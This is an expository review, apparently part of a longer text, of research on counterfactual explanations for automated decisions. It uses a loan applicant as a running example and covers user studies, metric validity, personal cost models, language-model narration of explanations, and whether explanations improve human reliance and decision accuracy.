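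A lender usually doesn't know everything that limits an applicant's choices. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, tests what happens when an explanation leaves out something important. Participants acted as career counselors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each résumé listed four skills, rated from zero to five stars, and participants could choose up to four courses to improve them. The students were struggling to pay their rent, so participants had to get them accepted as soon as possible.

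For some students, participants saw a counterfactual, an example of a résumé that would have succeeded. For others, they saw the three most important skills in order, similar to the principal reasons that US lenders have to give. The hiring model did not take into account when courses were held. In half of the cases, the timetable allowed the student to take the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the other half, following the counterfactual took three semesters, although a faster solution existed.

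| Result for 100 participants | Counterfactual | Ranked reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Successful applications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, suitable timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, unsuitable timetable | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this explanation | 74% | 26% |

Most people copied the counterfactual even when it made the student wait. People given ranked reasons more often looked for an alternative, such as courses in the second most important skill when those started sooner. They succeeded about as often as people given the counterfactual and were faster when the timetable was unsuitable, but three-quarters of the participants preferred the counterfactual because it was more specific.

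The researchers designed the unsuitable timetables to cause this problem, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it does. The hiring model was also a simple weighted sum, so the skills rank in the same order for every student. With the lender's black box, debt may matter most for one applicant and savings for another, so a ranked list could be less helpful.

In a later experiment with 102 people, Upadhyay and colleagues compared ranked reasons with two counterfactuals shown together. The counterfactuals led to more successful applications, but students still had to wait longer when the timetable was unsuitable. For the lender's applicant, a sensible compromise might be two or three options together with the main reasons, so that someone who can follow none of the options can still use the reasons. The experiments did not test this combination.

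### Whether standard measures match people's judgments

Researchers usually compare counterfactual methods by calculated measures such as closeness and realism, as in the CEL benchmark. According to a review that Warren and colleagues cite, only 21 percent of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard measures of counterfactual explanations with people's ratings. The researchers generated 85 counterfactuals for boosted-tree models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated obesity levels, or predicted heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals on five questions, including whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into one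 quality score.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one of the seven measures, the "trust score", correlated significantly with this score. The trust score compares the altered case's distance from training cases with the same predicted label to its distance from those with other labels. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in the ratings. The other six measures, including closeness and the number of changed features, had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value.

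The results also varied by dataset. For mushrooms, several measures correlated negatively with people's ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, several correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), and for heart disease there was no clear relationship. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom result as a preference for small changes and the obesity result as a preference for more comprehensive explanations. But on their scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they don't state whether they reversed it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, people's preferences were the opposite of what they describe.

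Combining the measures hardly helped. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and most of the resulting models predicted the ratings worse than always guessing the average. But with 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Participants also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any calculation could match their ratings. The evidence is strong enough to reject these measures as a substitute for asking people, but too weak to show which of them are useless.

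Rating an explanation is also different from being willing to act on it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested whether 362 people were more willing to accept advice that required smaller changes. Neither the size of the changes nor the number of changed features was related to their willingness, according to Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*.

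### A model of personal costs

Choudhury and colleagues looked for a better measure. The basic distance adds up the changes after dividing each by the feature's range. Theirs also multiplies each change by a weight for how hard the person finds it:

cost = Σ *wₖ* × |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / rangeₖ

The weights can change which advice is better for the lender's applicant. On the earlier distance, which used typical spreads instead of ranges, paying off $6,000 of debt has a distance of 0.75 and saving $6,000 has a distance of 1.5. If this applicant finds changes in debt three times as hard as changes in savings, the distance for paying off the debt rises to 2.25, and saving becomes the better advice.

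In a pilot study, 20 people each looked at 20 refused loan applications and chose between two ways to get approved. One was closer to the original application, and the other was easier according to weights based on the researchers' guesses about how difficult each change would be. People chose the closer option in 63.8 percent of cases, so the weights matched their preferences less well than using no weights at all. The participants' comments suggested why. One person, for example, would rather have changed employers than borrowed less, but the researchers had ranked these changes differently.

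In the main study, 41 people took part in two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they made 25 choices between pairs of changes, and the researchers used these to estimate personal weights with the Bradley-Terry model, as in AReS but with real people's answers. In the second, they chose between the closest option and the one with the lowest personal cost, and picked the lowest-cost option 80.2 percent of the time.

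The second interview also showed that people limit how large a change they will accept. The interviewer made a preferred change gradually larger, for example by raising the required income in steps of $500, until the person rejected it or switched to the alternative. One participant would not consider a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Rounding the numbers made no difference, and people chose the rounded version 50.6 percent of the time.

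Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-step model. It first removes every option with a change beyond the person's limit, then picks the one with the lowest personal cost. The model predicted 84.4 percent of choices, which they present as a large improvement on the 63.8 percent for closeness. The two figures are not comparable because they come from different people and different pairs of options. The 84.4 percent is also 27 correct predictions out of 32, on data from the same study that the model was based on. With so few choices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 93 percent.

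The 80.2 percent figure is better evidence because it comes from a direct comparison, although the researchers chose pairs in which closeness and personal cost disagreed. The participants, many recruited through student mailing lists, were also deciding about imaginary loans. A lender would have to ask each applicant to make many choices to estimate the weights. Asking "Which of these can you not change, and how far could you change the others?" would take a minute and probably avoid the worst advice.

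### Counterfactuals worded by a language model

A language model could hold such a conversation and then put the result into plain words. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) proposes a language-model system that turns counterfactuals for data such as credit records into short narratives for users. Finding the counterfactual and writing the text are separate steps, and either can introduce errors.

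*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) warns against letting language models explain predictions made from tabular data. It argues that they often produce plausible justifications with no basis in the predictive model, because they draw on associations in their training text. Their responses may also change when a table's rows and columns are swapped. The paper adds that language models lose information about the size of numbers when they break the numbers into pieces of text.

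The first point is more serious for the lender. Many texts link high debt to refused loans, so a language model can easily write that debt was "high compared with your savings" whether or not the black box compares the two. The point about numbers is less convincing for current systems, since the language model in Liu and Yang's stroke experiment matched numerical black boxes very closely. But that model could query the black boxes repeatedly, whereas one that only rewrites a finished counterfactual cannot check its additions.

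*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) tested how often a language model could correctly explain why an image model was unsure about a picture, for instance because the picture was noisy or pixelated. When the language model also received a version altered by one of the better methods, which the image model could handle with confidence, its explanation was correct about a third of the time. This was clearly more often than without the altered version, but the language model still often made things up. Training it on examples of correct explanations raised its accuracy considerably. Finding the cause of a problem in a picture is harder than rewording a sentence about debt, so explanations of loan decisions would probably be wrong much less often.

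Errors are also common when the language model has to find the counterfactual itself. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models edit texts to change the label a classifier gave them. When they simply told Llama 3.3 to make a small edit to a news article, the label changed in only 42 percent of cases. They then ran each edit through the classifier and, if the label had not changed, had Llama criticize its attempt and try again. This raised the success rate to 90 percent. Stopping at the first success was important because further editing could undo it. The language models were well behind the best ones of late 2026, but a stronger model's counterfactuals would also need to be checked with the classifier.

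To apply this to its own letters, the lender can find the counterfactual with an ordinary search program and confirm it with the black box. After the language model has written the text, a simple program can compare every number in it with the original result. Claims that the language model added need separate checks. To test "or less", the lender could query the black box with debts of $13,000, $10,000 and $5,000. It should delete the remark about savings unless it has evidence that the black box makes that comparison.

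## Whether explanations lead to better decisions

A loan officer can read a well-worded counterfactual, understand it, and still make worse decisions because of it. Understanding a model means being able to predict its output. Trust is an attitude toward the model that researchers usually measure with ratings. Reliance is how often the officer follows the model, whether or not it is right. Deciding well means approving people who will repay and refusing people who won't.

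In earlier experiments, misleading rules raised law students' trust in a discriminatory bail model, and people who saw the formula of a simple price model corrected its mistakes less than people who didn't see it.

### More reliance, worse decisions

Suppose an officer decides on 100 applications, and the black box is right about 80 of them. The lender then adds an explanation to each prediction:

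| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right | 60 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Reliance | 66% | 78% |
| Right decisions | 60 + 14 = 74 | 64 + 6 = 70 |

The officer follows the model more often and makes four more mistakes. For yes-no decisions in general, if the model is right in a share *a* of cases, then

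change in right decisions = *a* × (change in following right outputs) − (1 − *a*) × (change in following wrong outputs)

Here that is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 = −4 percentage points.

Experiments with explanations in ordinary language have found similar patterns. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model led people to rely more on predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised it by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from people following right advice more often, since they overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations, compared with 40.0 percent without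 them.

The effect of an explanation can also depend on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at people who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion came with a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those with experience. When it came with a bar chart, the experienced group switched 59.0 percent of the time.

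### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging explanations by how much they improve decisions. Their argument starts from a surprising result, which depends on these premises:

1. The decision maker chooses an action, and its score depends on a fact that is still unknown, such as whether the applicant will repay.
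2. The decision maker has the facts of the case, *x*, and the model's prediction, *ŷ*.
3. A program computes the explanation *z* from *x* and *ŷ* alone.
4. An ideal reasoner knows how often each outcome follows each combination of facts, and always picks the action with the highest expected score.
5. Anything computed from *x* and *ŷ* contains no information about the outcome that *x* and *ŷ* lack.

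If *R* is the ideal reasoner's expected score, it follows that

*R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *ŷ*)

Suppose 70 percent of applicants with exactly the same facts as the 32-year-old repay their loans. The ideal reasoner already knows this, so learning that the black box would have approved the applicant with a debt of 14 doesn't change the 70 percent estimate. For the same reason, even the prediction doesn't help an ideal reasoner who has all the features the model uses. If explanations help people, it must be because people fall short of this ideal.

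The premise about the ideal reasoner's knowledge is the least realistic, because no loan officer knows all these frequencies. A model trained on thousands of borrowers has learned patterns that the officer may never have seen, and an explanation can reveal some of them. So the human limits in this argument include lack of experience as well as poor reasoning. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of person who perceives the facts imprecisely and another who has the right beliefs but chooses badly. They add that someone who knows nothing about either the task or the model's accuracy has no basis for judging an explanation, and would benefit only if it directly gave something like the probability that the prediction is right.

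### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values, which can be illustrated with 100 applicants, 60 of whom would repay. Every right decision scores one point.

| Who decides | What they know | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | Only that 60 of 100 repay | 60 |
| Ideal reasoner | All the facts of each case | 85 |
| Ideal reasoner | Only the officer's decisions | 75 |
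| Loan officer | The facts and the prediction | 75 |
| Loan officer | The facts, the prediction and an explanation | 78 |

The *theoretical value* is the most that anyone could gain from using the facts of each case instead of treating everyone alike. Here it is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. It is the same for every explanation method because it depends only on the decision. The lender can calculate it before testing any explanations, and if it is close to zero, no explanation can help much.

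The *human-complementary value* is the part of this gain that the officer's own decisions don't capture, here 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. In this calculation, the ideal reasoner makes the best possible use of the officer's decisions. If most of the people the officer refused would have repaid, the ideal reasoner would approve them and score higher than the officer.

The *behavioral value* is the actual effect of showing the explanation, here 0.78 − 0.75 = 0.03. Measuring it requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the explanation or not. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the overall repayment rate. In that case, telling them the rate would also help.

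An explanation also has an *independent* value, which is how much an ideal reasoner would gain from seeing the explanation alone. If the lender's counterfactuals alone were enough for 70 right decisions, their independent value would be 0.10. The reasoner would still need the facts of the case to gain the full 0.25.

### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues applied these definitions to hospital records with chest X-rays. The imagined doctor decides whether to order a biopsy for a possible heart problem. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the problem and 0 if not, and skipping it always scores 0.5. The researchers used blood tests to label which patients had the problem.

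The theoretical gain from making full use of the patient's information was about 0.12, or roughly 25 percent of the score of someone who treats all patients alike. This figure does not measure the effect of any explanation.

They then compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the disease from the X-ray: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different prediction, which they call a counterfactual. Both kinds of similar-patient example had a higher independent value than LIME and SHAP, but all four values were far below 0.12, so an ideal reasoner would still have to study the X-ray.

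The analysis simulated doctors' decisions by applying a set of rules to old radiology reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that these simulated decisions were hardly better than treating everyone alike. Real doctors would probably do better, leaving less for an explanation to add. Even compared with the simulated decisions, the explanations alone added little. The counterfactual was a real patient who might differ in many ways, so the result doesn't apply directly to statements like "if debt had been 14".

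### Fake hotel reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier experiments in which people judged reviews. Lai and Tan asked participants whether hotel reviews were fake, and Bansal and colleagues asked whether reviews of books or beer were positive. The table shows the behavioral value, which is the change in people's accuracy when an explanation is added to the prediction.

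| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +0.10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +0.07 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that a small pilot without explanations could have predicted this disappointing result.

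Random highlighting gives no reasons for the model's predictions, yet it improved decisions nearly as much as the similar reviews did. Most likely, any highlighting led people to follow the model more, which helps when the model is much better at the task than they are. Better decisions therefore don't prove that people understood the model's reasons.

### The meta-analysis

Guo and colleagues also cite "a recent meta-analysis of 370 studies" in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions. That meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 effect sizes, not 370 studies, from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. One experiment could contribute several effect sizes, for example one for each kind of explanation.

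Vaccaro and colleagues measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, or −0.27 for decision tasks). Seeing an explanation made no significant difference in either comparison.

This analysis is good evidence against a large benefit from explanations in general, but it doesn't show that the benefit is zero. It compared experiments with and without explanations, and the two groups also differed in their tasks and participants. The effects varied widely between experiments, so an average near zero could include some explanations that help and others that harm.

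### Therapists and wrong advice

Few experiments test counterfactuals with professionals. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew recruited ten laypeople and seven therapists who averaged almost 13 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rated the movement. After rating each video, they saw a neural network's rating and could change their own.

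Every participant used two versions of the system, with eight cases each. One version showed the three most important features according to SHAP, and the other added counterfactuals stated in terms of measurements such as joint angles. Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the network was wrong in five out of eight.

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs followed | Right decisions |
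|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 fewer of 35 | 6 fewer of 21 | 5 more of 56 |
| Laypeople | 28 fewer of 50 | 4 fewer of 30 | 24 more of 80 |

With counterfactuals, participants made 29 more right decisions out of 136, an increase of 21 percentage points. The abstract reports this 21 percent as the reduction in over-reliance on wrong outputs, but participants followed 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs, a drop of 46 points. They also followed 10 fewer of the 51 right outputs, a drop of 20 points. The therapists' improvement in right decisions was small enough to be due to chance.

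Counterfactuals made people more skeptical in general, which helped because the network was usually wrong on the cases chosen for the study. The network did much better in normal use, with F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.79 on the two parts of the rating. If it were right 80 percent of the time and people changed their behavior by the same amounts, right decisions would fall by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 46, or about 7 points. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 70 percent. This calculation is rough, because people might be less skeptical of a better model, but it shows how much the benefit depends on the unusual choice of cases.

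Even with counterfactuals, people's ratings generally got worse after they saw the network's output. When the network was wrong, the therapists' F1 score fell by 2.8 points with counterfactuals and 8.6 without them, and the laypeople's fell by 14.0 and 18.0, respectively. Participants trusted the system with counterfactuals less (45 out of 100, compared with 74) and found it less useful, although it led to fewer mistakes.

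### Learning to decide without the model

Explanations might also improve the decisions people later make alone. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people recruited online. A contrastive explanation compares two possible answers, such as why treatment A is better than treatment B, while a counterfactual compares two versions of the case. The two kinds of explanation are largely the same when there are only two possible answers, as for a loan.

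Participants tried to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For example, Natalie was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favor of the AI's suggestion, pilates. The contrastive one said that many people would choose resistance training, then explained that pilates is better for flexibility. A second model, trained on other people's choices, had predicted that people would likely make the mistake of choosing resistance training.

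Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The AI's suggestion was right in 10 of the 14.

| Help | Right answers with help | Wrong suggestions followed | Right answers alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, after the person had answered | 57% | 59% | 43% |

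The contrastive explanations improved people's later answers significantly more than the ordinary ones did. The difference was 8 points, or less than half a question out of five, and Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether it lasted. The explanations didn't make people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. But when the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was always wrong too, so the comparison couldn't lead anyone to the right answer.

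A loan officer sees hundreds of cases, so a small gain in skill could matter more than a slightly better decision on the current application. But the exercise task involved many facts that people could learn, such as which exercises improve flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks like hiring, and lending is probably similar.

### Evidence from real workplaces

No field experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test counterfactuals on real decisions about people. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports an older field experiment that tested SHAP at a European public employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. Counselors saw a model's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, could override it, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. At three of six job centers, they also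 saw the six features that had contributed most to the estimate.

Wan and colleagues inferred from the counselors' assessments which facts the counselors considered important, such as age or receiving a certain benefit. Showing SHAP raised confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four of its features matched these beliefs than when none did. Such a match doesn't make the prediction more accurate, so the extra confidence may be unjustified.

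The study measured confidence, not whether the assessments were right. The researchers assigned only six job centers to groups, but the statistical test treated each assessment as if it had been assigned separately, so the result is less certain than the published significance levels suggest. A counterfactual could have a similar effect on a loan officer who already believes that debt is what matters.

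### Why some explanations help when the average doesn't

One possible reason is that most experiments give people no chance to learn when the model is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. They again compared people using AI with the better of the person and the AI alone:

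| | Effect sizes | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about those 10 papers could be responsible. Lenders would also find good feedback hard to provide, because a default may come years after the decision and a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

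Whether people using an AI do better than the AI alone also depends on how good they are at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same setup for different tasks. The AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judging the reviews were 55 percent accurate on their own and 69 percent accurate with the AI, which is still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81 percent accurate on their own and 90 percent accurate with the AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

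A loan officer may also know facts that the model lacks. Suppose the 32-year-old paid off $6,000 of debt last week, and the lender's records don't show it. The officer might not think of this when reading "refuse", but would when reading that a debt of $14,000 would have led to approval. The officer can learn from the counterfactual which private knowledge is relevant, even though it contains no new information about repayment. This benefit can't appear in an experiment where participants and the model are given the same facts.

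Reading explanations takes effort, and people may stop reading them carefully. In Lee and Chew's experiment, counterfactuals added 18 seconds to an average of 57 seconds per case. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt the AI's answer. Showing them only when a person's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 percent. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations.

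The same result can look like a success or a failure depending on the comparison. Suppose loan officers are right 70 percent of the time alone, 80 percent with the model's prediction, and 82 percent with the prediction and a counterfactual, while the model alone is right 85 percent of the time. Officers who see both are 12 points better than officers alone and 3 points worse than the model alone, but the counterfactual added only 2 points. Neither Lee and Chew nor Buçinca and colleagues included a group that saw the prediction without an explanation, so their results show which explanation worked better but not whether either was better than none.

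*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction itself in loan decisions. One group gets no AI, and another gets the prediction with the model's confidence and accuracy. Four more groups get the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar applicants, SHAP values, an anchor, or three counterfactuals. A lender could run the same test with its own officers on past applications, although it knows the outcome only for applicants it approved.
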